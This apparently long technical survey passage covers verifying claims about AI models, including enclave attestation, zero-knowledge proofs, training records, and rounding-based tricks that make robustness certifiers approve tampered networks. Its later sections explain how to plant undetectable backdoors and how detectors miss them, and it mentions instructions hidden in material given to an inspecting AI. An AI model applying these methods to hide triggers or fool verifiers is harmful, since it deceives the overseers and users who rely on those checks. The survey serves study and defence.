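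Even if the provider used the declared model, rerunning it may not reproduce the output exactly, because different hardware can round the same calculation differently (*Hawkeye*, 2026). *TAO* (2025) therefore calculates how much rounding error each operation could produce and rejects larger differences. Swapping the model or quantising it without disclosure usually produces differences far above these limits, but any tolerance can let small deliberate changes through. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes the need for a tolerance by reproducing every rounding step of the provider's GPU on an ordinary processor.

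The commitment has to cover the filters, their thresholds, any hidden instructions and the code that runs the service, as well as the weights. In Anthropic's 2025 test, for instance, the fault was in the service, not the classifiers.

### Attestable Audits step by step

An auditor needs the weights to rerun a computation, but secure hardware can help show that a service runs the model that was tested without giving the weights to anyone. It runs a program in an *enclave*, an isolated part of a machine with encrypted memory, which the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the software the enclave started with.

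Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine these features as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and test data.
2. An enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a hash of the software together with the key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature and the hash. The developer then sends the weights in a form that only the enclave can decrypt, and the auditor sends the test code and data in the same way.
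4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the model and the test code from interfering with anything else in the enclave.
5. The enclave hashes the weights and the test material. The hardware signs a statement linking these hashes to the overall score, and the enclave publishes both the score and the statement in a public log.
6. When the model goes into service, a new enclave fetches the statement from the log, loads the weights and shuts down if their hash is not the tested one.
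7. With each reply, the user receives a signed statement covering the hash of the weights, the prompt, the reply and the score.

(The paper's pseudocode for step 5 signs the hashes but leaves out the score. An implementation would have to include it, or someone could publish a different score beside a valid signature.)

A user can check that a reply came from the tested weights and that those weights earned the stated score. If the reply is harmful, the user can show the signed statement to a regulator. But the user can't judge whether the test was any good if its code and data are secret. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such hardware system, stresses that attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct. Each statement also covers only one reply, so a provider could still send a different model's answers to users who don't check.

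The enclave can also quantise the weights and sign a statement linking the quantised model to the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then test the quantised model and rely on the result to deploy the original. The statement doesn't justify this, because it proves where the quantised model came from, not that the two models behave alike. In their measurements, the quantised model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the original 58.9%, although some other settings also differed.

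The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only 10%, but roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the overhead came from running the model without a GPU. By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

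Newer hardware has largely removed this obstacle. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the secure mode on NVIDIA's GPUs adds less than 7% for a Llama model of this size and almost nothing for one with 70 billion weights. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that this mode couldn't span several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how, on the Blackwell generation, attestation now covers the main processor and the GPUs, and the links between GPUs are encrypted.

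### Trusting the hardware

An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware maker's signature. In the prototype, Amazon both supplied the secure hardware and ran the machines, so everyone had to trust Amazon. Zingg and colleagues likewise note that attested training moves trust from the developer to the hardware maker. This is still worthwhile if the hardware maker has less to gain than the developer from a false hardening claim.

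The verifier must also trust whoever has physical possession of the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets with a device inserted between a memory module and its slot. Both work because the hardware produces the same ciphertext whenever it encrypts the same data at the same memory address. Good physical security at the data centre makes such attacks harder, which can reassure the verifier if an independent cloud company owns the data centre. But a developer that runs the model in its own data centre has the physical access needed to carry them out.

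*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation from one generation of AMD processors, without physical access to them. Anyone with a genuine attestation key can sign false statements about any model.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each user can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a result harder to fake, but it puts the weights at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of the systems could leak them.

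### When the same weights give different answers

Even if the attestation is genuine and the hash matches, a certificate for those weights may be false for the running program, because most certifiers assume exact arithmetic. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision has 24 binary digits. It can store 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but the next number it can store is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, and

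2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0.

In double precision, which has 53 binary digits, the answer is 1. The order of operations matters too, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 even in single precision. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many inputs it processes at once.

Szász and colleagues turned sums like these into switches and built them into a network that reads handwritten digits. The network was 98.11% accurate in one state of the switch and 0.11% accurate in the other. One version worked normally in double precision and failed in single precision. Another failed when a GPU processed one image at a time but worked when the same GPU processed ten together.

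They then ran eight certifiers, one of them in three set-ups, on the first 100 test images. They counted a certifier as misled unless it detected the hidden behaviour every time.

| Certifiers | Precision switch | Order switch 1 | Order switch 2 | Order switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (three set-ups), GCP-CROWN | misled | not misled | misled | misled |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | misled | not misled | not misled | misled |

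The third order switch misled every certifier, but none of the eight environments in the study triggered it. The precision switch also misled every certifier, and it is more worrying because an ordinary change of number format is enough to trigger it.

Rounding can also make robustness proofs wrong for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) adversarially trained two small networks and adjusted the brightness of each test picture until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust on it. They then searched within the certified limit for an image that the running program labelled differently. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which comprised 64 pictures tested with five ways of running the network. CROWN certified none of the adjusted pictures because its bounds are looser, but Jia and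 Rinard also obtained a false certification from it by choosing the network's weights.

Such accidents seem rare on ordinary inputs. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates on the test images of three normally trained networks, at the usual limits, and found none. But a dishonest developer can easily create them. Murray created some by adding a constant of a million or more to each value in a late layer and cancelling it in the next. Near a million, single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a signal of 0.3 comes back as 0.3125. The constants have almost no effect in exact arithmetic, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 digit images. Murray found false certificates for 24 of those images, and for 204 and 370 images in two other datasets.

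The choice of GPU can be a trigger as well. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered image classifiers so that a chosen picture got one label on one NVIDIA GPU and a different label on another. This worked more than 94% of the time for every pair of GPUs that didn't compute identical results. A verifier could therefore test the same weights the service uses, on the chosen picture, and get the correct label while the service's GPU gives the wrong one. The attack became unreliable beyond about four pictures per model, so it suits an attacker with a specific target. One more training step left at most 6% of the backdoors working, but it changes the weights, so the developer would need a new hash and new certificates.

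### Certifying the program that runs

Claiming slightly less than the certifier proved, such as resistance up to 0.09999 instead of 0.1, is not a reliable fix because, as Jia and Rinard point out, someone who controls the weights may be able to enlarge the effect of rounding at will. Murray instead uses the weights to calculate a limit on the rounding error that holds whatever the order of the additions. The right label's lead must then exceed the most an attacker could change it plus the most rounding could distort it, at both the original and the altered image. This check rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it takes milliseconds per image. So far it has handled only fairly small, simple networks. In 16-bit precision, which is common in large models, its limits on rounding error are too loose to certify anything useful.

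Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a small step, such as 1/256, so the computer adds integers, and their sum is exact in any order unless it overflows. With 8-bit weights and inputs between −127 and 127, no product exceeds 16,129, and a 32-bit total can hold about 133,000 such products. A sum designed to act as a switch would give the same result on every machine. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to get certificates that hold for the running program, and Jia and Rinard also recommend quantised arithmetic.

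This is the cleanest solution for small classifiers. But coarser numbers can reduce accuracy, and Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had done much less work on training and certifying quantised networks. The certifier must also analyse the fixed-point network, including how it rounds between layers.

A developer who keeps floating point can instead fix the precision, the order of operations and the rounding rules, and have the certifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are then valid for the running program. For a closed service, the attestation would have to specify not only the weights but also the GPU, the software version and the batch size, since changing any of those three could change the order of the additions.

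## Proving robustness or training while the weights stay secret

Zero-knowledge proofs are useful when a developer refuses to hand over the weights and a verifier does not trust the hardware maker behind an attestation. The developer commits to the weights, then proves a statement about them without revealing anything else. The statement might be that the model is robust at a particular input, that the developer trained it in a particular way, or that it produced a particular answer.

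### Checking a calculation without seeing the numbers

The developer first rewrites the calculation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a protocol called *sumcheck* that lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

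In this example, the developer claims that the function g(x, y) = 3x + y + 2xy sums to 10 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The developer adds up over y alone and sends the result, 8x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 9, add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where 8x + 1 is 41. The developer sends g(5, y) = 15 + 11y, and the verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, 15 and 26, add up to 41.
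3. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, where 15 + 11y is 92. The developer shows that g(5, 7) is 92.

A developer who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines meet at most at one point, so at a random x the false line almost always gives a false value. The developer then has to defend that value in step 2, and step 3 shows that it is false. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds.

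In a real proof, g depends on the hidden weights. The commitment lets the developer reveal one value computed from them and prove it correct, which is enough for step 3. Random masks stop the other messages from leaking information. For non-linear steps, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The verifier has little to do, but the developer must account for every intermediate number, so proving a calculation takes far longer than doing it.

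### PANDA step by step

PANDA, a system by Zhong and colleagues, proves that a network with secret weights is robust at one input. It uses CROWN, a certifier that bounds a network's score with straight lines.

1. The developer and the verifier agree on the input, ε, the network's design and the property to prove.
2. The developer runs CROWN in the ordinary way, outside the proof, and keeps all the intermediate results.
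3. The developer commits to the weights and to those results.
4. The developer proves that the matrix calculations are right, that every straight line is a valid bound, and that the final bound rules out a change of label.
5. The verifier checks the proof against the commitments.

The developer only has to prove that CROWN's lines bound the function, not how CROWN found them. In the small network used earlier to explain CROWN, one ReLU's input ranged from −0.2 to 0.2 and its upper line was 0.5*z* + 0.1. The line meets the ReLU at both ends of this range, where the values are 0 and 0.2. Because a ReLU only bends upwards, it can't rise above the line in between, so checking the two ends is enough. Smoother functions such as tanh need checks at four points.

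The largest networks tested classify handwritten digits and have 2.9 million weights. On one processor core, generating a proof took just under four minutes with ReLUs and about five and a half with tanh, and checking it took 10 to 14 seconds. FairProof, the earlier system, handles networks with about 100 weights. The proof lets the developer keep the weights secret, but even checking it takes over 20 times as long as running the certifier, CROWN, with access to the weights. CROWN takes less than half a second on the largest networks.

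PANDA is far from able to handle large language models. Llama 3.1, from 2024, has a version with 405 billion weights, about 140,000 times as many as PANDA's largest network, and Kimi K2 has about a trillion, roughly 345,000 times as many as that network. PANDA's running time also grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer. In any case, PANDA can prove only what CROWN can certify, and nobody can compute CROWN certificates for a large language model.

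Two gaps remain even for small networks. First, the code Zhong and colleagues tested uses simpler protocols that don't hide the weights, though they expect versions that do to take only a small multiple of the time. Second, the proof covers a version of CROWN that works in rounded whole numbers. They haven't proved that rounding never makes a network look more robust than it is, and for one digit network it shifted the bounds by 6.3%. A verifier should therefore be wary of a proof with a narrow margin. Azkaban, a rival system, accounts for rounding rigorously, but its proofs are larger and take longer.

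### Who should choose the inputs

A developer can't produce a valid proof of a false statement but can choose which true statements to prove. If a certifier succeeds on 3,500 of 10,000 test images, the developer could publish 3,500 valid proofs and not mention the other 6,500 images. Zhong and colleagues warn of this kind of selection. Their tests used only inputs that CROWN had already certified, so PANDA's success on all of them doesn't measure how often a network is robust. For one small text classifier, CROWN had certified three properties out of 100.

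The verifier should choose the inputs at random, and only after the developer has committed to the weights. If the developer knew the inputs beforehand, it could train the model to be robust only at those points. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order for tests of language models.

The verifier should count every missing proof as a failure. If the developer produces proofs for 70 of 200 random inputs, the share of all such inputs it could prove is between about 28% and 42%, with 95% confidence. At PANDA's speed on the largest ReLU network, 70 proofs would take about four and a half hours on one core. The verifier needs to set ε and record every commitment, because a developer who can quietly withdraw a model after a bad result can keep submitting models until one passes.

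### SecureCROWN and honest participants

PANDA requires both sides to know the input. A hospital that wants to check a model on a patient's record may not be allowed to share the record, while the developer won't share the model. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, which is designed for such cases and hides both the record and the model.

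It splits every secret number into two shares that look random. For example, 37 could become 81 and 56, which add up to 137, or 37 modulo 100. Each side holds one share and computes on it. The two sides can do additions without contacting each other. Multiplications use random numbers from a third party, the "trusted dealer". At the end, the developer sends its share of CROWN's final bound to the hospital, which adds its own share and learns whether the model is certified. A run takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection.

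Song and colleagues assume that both sides follow the protocol and that the dealer colludes with neither. A verifier who doubts the developer can't assume this. A dishonest developer could add 5 to its last share, and the hospital would get a bound 5 too high and see no sign of tampering. The developer could also enter different weights from the ones it sells. SecureCROWN suits two parties who trust each other to run the software properly but can't exchange their data.

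### Proving how a model was trained

A zero-knowledge proof of training covers the calculations that produced the weights. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a developer whose proof passes must have used only permitted data, kept to the declared settings, and applied every update in order. The training method usually becomes public, since the verifier must know which calculation to check. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this method is often a trade secret.

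The main obstacle is computing time. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds to prove one training update of an image classifier with 10 million weights. A modest run of 100 passes through CIFAR-10, in batches of 128 images, has about 39,000 updates, which would take 13 months to prove at that rate. Adversarial training with ten attack steps needs nearly eight times as much computation per update, so proving it would take more than eight years.

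Fine-tuning can take less computation to prove, relative to model size, because a developer can freeze most of the weights and train a small add-on. VeriLoRA proves one such update for models of 3 to 13 billion weights in two to four minutes, which Xia and colleagues say is about a thousand times as long as the update itself takes.

### Training records and partial replay

An approach that takes less computation is for the developer to save the weights at regular intervals during training and let the verifier rerun a few randomly chosen stretches. If the results match, the record is probably accurate. This is good at detecting widespread cheating but can easily miss a small change. If one of 10,000 stretches is false and the verifier reruns 100, the chance of catching it is 1%.

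The record can also be fake. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers found ways to forge the first records of this kind with little computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem. It gives the example of a training program that does no training and copies finished weights from a file labelled as data. A rerun would match the record perfectly, so the verifier must also examine the code and data.

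*Training Witnesses* moves most of the checking to the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, add software to the training run that does the following:

1. After every update, take a short fingerprint of the weights by combining them along fixed random directions.
2. Add the fingerprint and a hash of the training data to a signed chain of records, so that nobody can alter an earlier entry unnoticed.
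3. Replay a random 1% of updates and check that each gives the recorded result.

A developer who falsifies 100 updates has a 37% chance of escaping every replay, and one who falsifies 500 has less than a 1% chance. To avoid detection, a developer who tampers with the weights between updates would have to leave the fingerprint unchanged, which requires altering many weights at once. Liu and Sharma tried to train a 100-million-weight model to behave differently while keeping the same fingerprint, and the check caught every attempt they report. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

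That is a tiny fraction of the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof, but it depends on a much stronger assumption. The signing software runs on the developer's own computers, protected mainly by scrambled code, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. But a developer has full control of the machine and plenty of time to try. The design also allows a cryptographic proof in place of the scrambled code, but the reported speeds are for the scrambled version. That version is more convincing as a guard against careless or mildly dishonest researchers than against a company with a lot to hide.

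### Why proof of adversarial training isn't proof of robustness

Even if all these problems were solved and a developer could prove every step of an adversarial training run, the resulting network could still be easy to attack. One-step adversarial training can end in catastrophic overfitting, which leaves the network with no resistance to stronger attacks. A proof that the developer carried out that training exactly as specified would still be valid.

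A developer can also follow a training recipe honestly and still get a weak model because the recipe is weak. The perturbation limit ε may be too small, or the defence may block the gradients that the training attack needs, as thermometer encoding did. Mislabelled training images teach the network wrong answers, and a proof that the developer used the committed data doesn't show that the labels are right. A dishonest developer can also influence the result somewhat by choosing the random numbers used in training.

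A proof of training is still useful alongside tests because it could show that the test images weren't in the training data, which would make a good score more meaningful. The canary audit tests a training method by running it again, and a proof of training could strengthen that audit by showing that the delivered model came from the same method. But robustness is a property of the finished weights, so a verifier has to attack or certify those weights to establish it.

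### Proving that an answer came from the committed model

Other systems prove that a particular answer came from the committed weights. This serves the same purpose as attestation without relying on a hardware maker. The table gives figures from a review by Xia and colleagues, who warn that differences in hardware and security settings make direct comparison unreliable.

| System | Model | Weights | Proving time per token |
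|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Largest model tested | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.34–0.47 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 0.69–0.94 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds |

The zkLLM figure is for processing a 2,048-token prompt in one pass, which takes 803 seconds in all. Generating a reply that way would require a new proof for each token. The last row comes from a company's blog post, which reports a speed about 20 times that of zkLLM on a model more than twice as large. If other groups can match that speed, routine proofs for mid-sized models will soon be practical.

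Proofs of inference could also make tests of a hidden model more trustworthy. A dishonest server could no longer fake a randomized smoothing certificate by giving every noisy copy of an input the same label, because it would have to prove that each label came from the committed weights. The verifier would need a proof for each of perhaps 2,000 copies.

Liang and colleagues' system is the nearest equivalent for language models. After the developer commits to the weights, the verifier sends test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The score could be the probability the model gives to a refusal after each harmful request. For a 512-token text and a model with 13 billion weights, they estimate that proving takes 131 seconds and checking takes less than half a second. They added separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data to get these times, so a complete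 system could take longer. The result would cover only the requests the verifier sent. Testing against an adaptive attacker would require many rounds of replies, and someone would have to judge whether each reply is harmful.

That judgement limits what a proof can cover. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that, in a standard model of cryptography, no zero-knowledge method works for every calculation that depends on an outside source such as human judgement. A general method exists if the source signs each answer. A panel of human judges could therefore sign its verdicts on a model's replies, and the developer could prove the total of those verdicts without publishing the replies. The total would include any mistakes the judges made.

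### Rival provers and a weak verifier

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, give the verifier two provers with opposing interests, such as two companies that each want to show that their model is better. The method assumes that at least one is honest, but the verifier doesn't need to know which. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The verifier draws random inputs and sends them to both provers.
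2. Each prover reports the two models' answers and the correct answer for every input.
3. If the reports differ, the verifier checks one disputed value and then uses the report of whichever prover was right about it.

An honest prover never reports a false value, so a single check exposes the liar. To compare two error rates to within 0.1 percentage points, a verifier working alone would need roughly a million correct answers. With two provers, it needs to establish only one correct answer, although it still has to draw the inputs and read the reports. This reduction matters most when correct answers are expensive to establish, for example when each requires a laboratory experiment.

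Comparing two models that almost never fail is harder, because random inputs rarely reveal a difference. Canetti and colleagues have a protocol for this too, but the provers may need time that grows exponentially with the input size. The researchers prove that this is unavoidable when provers can only query the models. For provers who can read the weights, they show that a protocol that always finished in polynomial time would give a polynomial-time method for 3SAT, a standard logic problem with no known method that fast.

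Refereed learning only ranks models, so the winner of a comparison may still be easy to attack. A rival can challenge a claim of worst-case robustness more simply, by finding an adversarial example and sending it to the verifier. If the weights are secret, the developer could deny that its model gives the wrong answer, but a proof of inference would show which answer it gives.

### What researchers on AI agreements consider feasible

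These problems would be harder for states that agree to limit AI, because a government has far more resources for cheating than a company. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, but the methods that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation.

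*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. The two reports are compatible, since many agreements would limit things that are easier to observe than a model's robustness.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes examining the evidence on isolated computers and keeps cryptographic proofs, such as zero-knowledge proofs, as a fallback for when they mature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an AI system could inspect the secret material and report only its conclusion. It rates this idea as moderately feasible within one to four years, but the inspecting model would have to resist jailbreaks, because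 the party under inspection could hide instructions in the material.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that proofs for the largest training runs are closer than this suggests. Earlier estimates put the extra computation for a proof at about 500,000 times that of the training itself. In their design, the developer records hashes during training and proves only the parts an auditor picks at random. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about three years away.

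They have not built the system, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, for a network with a million or more weights, which they say nobody has done. Kaizen's proofs do cover gradients for a larger network, but in fixed-point arithmetic, while the new design has to check the floating-point numbers that the chips produce. If that turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

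## What a dishonest developer can hide from an inspector who has the weights

If the developer hands over the weights, the training data and working code, the verifier can run any attack or certifier. But the developer may still have planted a backdoor that only someone with a secret key can trigger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company may have built in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key calculate a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that gets the loan approved. It could sell these changes to applicants. The bank can easily check the network's accuracy on past applications, but this wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because almost none of them would contain the right change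 by accident.

### What counts as undetectable

A backdoor for a given training method consists of two programs. The first trains a network and produces a secret key along with it. The second takes any input and the key, and returns an altered input, within a stated distance of the original, that receives a different label. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can tell the first program's networks from those of the honest training method. For every such test, the difference

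| P(test flags a backdoored network) − P(test flags an honest network) |,

known as the test's *advantage*, must be negligible. This means that as the developer increases a security setting *n*, such as the length of the key, the advantage shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

A backdoor may be undetectable only to tests with black-box access, or also to tests that read every weight, which is much harder to achieve. Both definitions refer to a single training method, so the same backdoor might be obvious in networks trained another way.

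### A backdoor that opens with a signature

The first construction works on any network and uses digital signatures. A private key produces signatures, a public key checks them, and nobody can forge a signature without the private key. The developer takes a finished network and adds a part that treats each input as a message followed by a signature and checks the signature. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary input, the network gives its usual answer. If it is valid, one bit of the message determines the network's answer.

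The developer could sign a photograph's visible content and write the signature into the lowest bits of some of its colour values. A common type of signature has 512 bits and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so this would alter about a sixth of those values, by at most 1/255 each.

This construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography needs the same assumption. Finding one of these adversarial examples would require forging a signature, so no efficient attack can do it, even with the weights. A network could therefore keep 75% robust accuracy under every attack anyone runs while its worst-case accuracy is zero. However, an inspector who reads the weights may notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

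### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction withstands white-box tests, but only for particular training methods. The main one is *random Fourier features*, a method from 2007 for networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)),

where *g* is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, *g*·*x* multiplies them by the inputs and adds up the products, and *b* is a random number between 0 and 1. These numbers stay fixed. Training sets only the weights that combine the units into a score.

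A dishonest developer picks a secret key *k*, a list of mostly zeros, and draws each *g* so that *g*·*k* is very close to a half-integer such as 3.5. Adding *k* to any input then reverses the sign of every unit's output. For example, if *g*·*x* + *b* is 0.1 and *g*·*k* is 3.5, the output changes from cos(0.2π) ≈ 0.81 to cos(7.2π) ≈ −0.81. The score also changes sign, which flips the label.

Apart from using these lists, the developer follows the training method exactly, on the agreed data. Telling the lists from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on them. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature backdoor, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by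 subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a version for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs.

### How far the result reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a training method whose networks never have adversarial examples. They conclude that if an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, a dishonest developer can produce a network in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can tell it from a robust one. They call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness, for both current and future training methods.

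If the verifier has only black-box access, the developer can always meet the condition by adding a signature check to any network, however robust. This is much harder when the verifier has the weights, because the signature check may then be visible and the random-features networks were never robust. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in those networks than the key provides. The same search must also work on networks of this type without the backdoor, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor.

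Kalavasis and colleagues later showed how to hide backdoors in a class of larger networks, including language models, by *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. The method is far too slow for practical use. It also requires the honest networks to contain obfuscated circuits, so an inspector could reasonably refuse any network that contains them.

### A certifier is also a test

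A sound certifier that runs in reasonable time is an efficient test, so it limits where an undetectable backdoor can exist. For the AD-CERT network described earlier, α,β-CROWN certified 65% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255. If a dishonest developer offered a similar network with a backdoor that works on every image with changes of at most 2/255, every image would have an adversarial example within that limit, and a sound certifier couldn't certify any of them. On 100 random images, the verifier would expect about 65 certificates from a network without the backdoor, but would get none from this one. The verifier doesn't need to find the key or know how the backdoor works to run this test.

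So if a backdoor like this is undetectable to white-box tests, every efficient and sound certifier must also fail to certify nearly all inputs to the honest networks. This limit doesn't apply to networks that a certifier can handle. If the certifier passes an image, no key can change that image's label within the certified distance, provided the certificate also allows for rounding in the program that runs. The 2022 result still shows that a training method's guarantee is not enough reason to trust a network, since the developer may not have used the method honestly.

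The random-features backdoor is consistent with this, even though it works when the developer trains the final weights by a method that provides robustness certificates. Those certificates cover only small changes to the outputs of the hidden units, and the key reverses all of those outputs at once. A sound certificate for the whole network, from input to label, could not cover a change as large as the key.

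The certifier leaves a dishonest developer plenty of room:

- **Uncertified inputs.** About a third of images get no certificate from the honest AD-CERT network. A backdoor that works only on such images would leave the certified share unchanged.
- **Larger changes.** A backdoor that needs changes of 24/255 can coexist with valid certificates at 8/255.
- **Large models.** Certifiers can't handle frontier language models at all, so a missing certificate is no evidence against one.

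### Backdoors in trained image classifiers

Until 2026 the white-box constructions applied to networks that few people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from an ordinary trained classifier and change only its last layers:

1. Choose a secret direction among the features that enter those layers, using only a few of the features.
2. Search for a trigger, a fixed pattern of changes of up to 24/255 per pixel, that pushes the features of any image in that direction.
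3. Adjust some weights so that each layer passes the signal on, and the last one turns it into the label the attacker wants.
4. Add random noise to the adjusted weights to hide the pattern.

Detecting the pattern is a case of *sparse PCA*, the problem of deciding whether random-looking data varies slightly more along one hidden direction that involves few coordinates. In a layer with 512 inputs, the direction would use 22, which can be chosen in about 10³⁸ ways. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method solves sparse PCA when the extra variation is small enough.

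The guarantee compares the backdoored network with a copy that has only the noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this comparison is fair because the noise barely changes the network's answers, so a detector that flags the copy is flagging a clean network. But ordinary training doesn't add this noise, so a verifier who could replay the training would reject both versions.

The table shows percentages averaged over ten runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs. For the last column, the researchers trained the final layers for 20 more passes on a small set of clean images.

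| Dataset and network | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger success | Trigger success after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
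| SVHN, vision transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB, small convolutional | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

Three published backdoor detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. With only ten networks of each kind per setting, chance alone could produce an advantage of about that size.

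Measuring accuracy is a much simpler test and works better. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor lowered the ResNet-18 networks' accuracy by 8.5 points, while the accuracy of the noise-only copies varied by only about 0.6 points between runs, so this test would tell most of these pairs apart. The theorem describes what happens as layers become ever wider, so this result doesn't refute it, but the guarantee doesn't yet hold for these networks. A verifier who has never seen the clean copy might still take the backdoored network for a mediocre one. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the accuracy loss was only 0.2 points, and few verifiers would notice it.

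### Different inputs, same output

Bogdanov and colleagues plant the opposite kind of failure, in which a large change to the input leaves the output almost the same. The first layer of their networks multiplies *n* inputs by a table of random numbers to give *m* outputs, where *m* is much smaller than *n*, and training never alters this table. The later layers cannot magnify or shrink differences very much. The inputs are whole numbers, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

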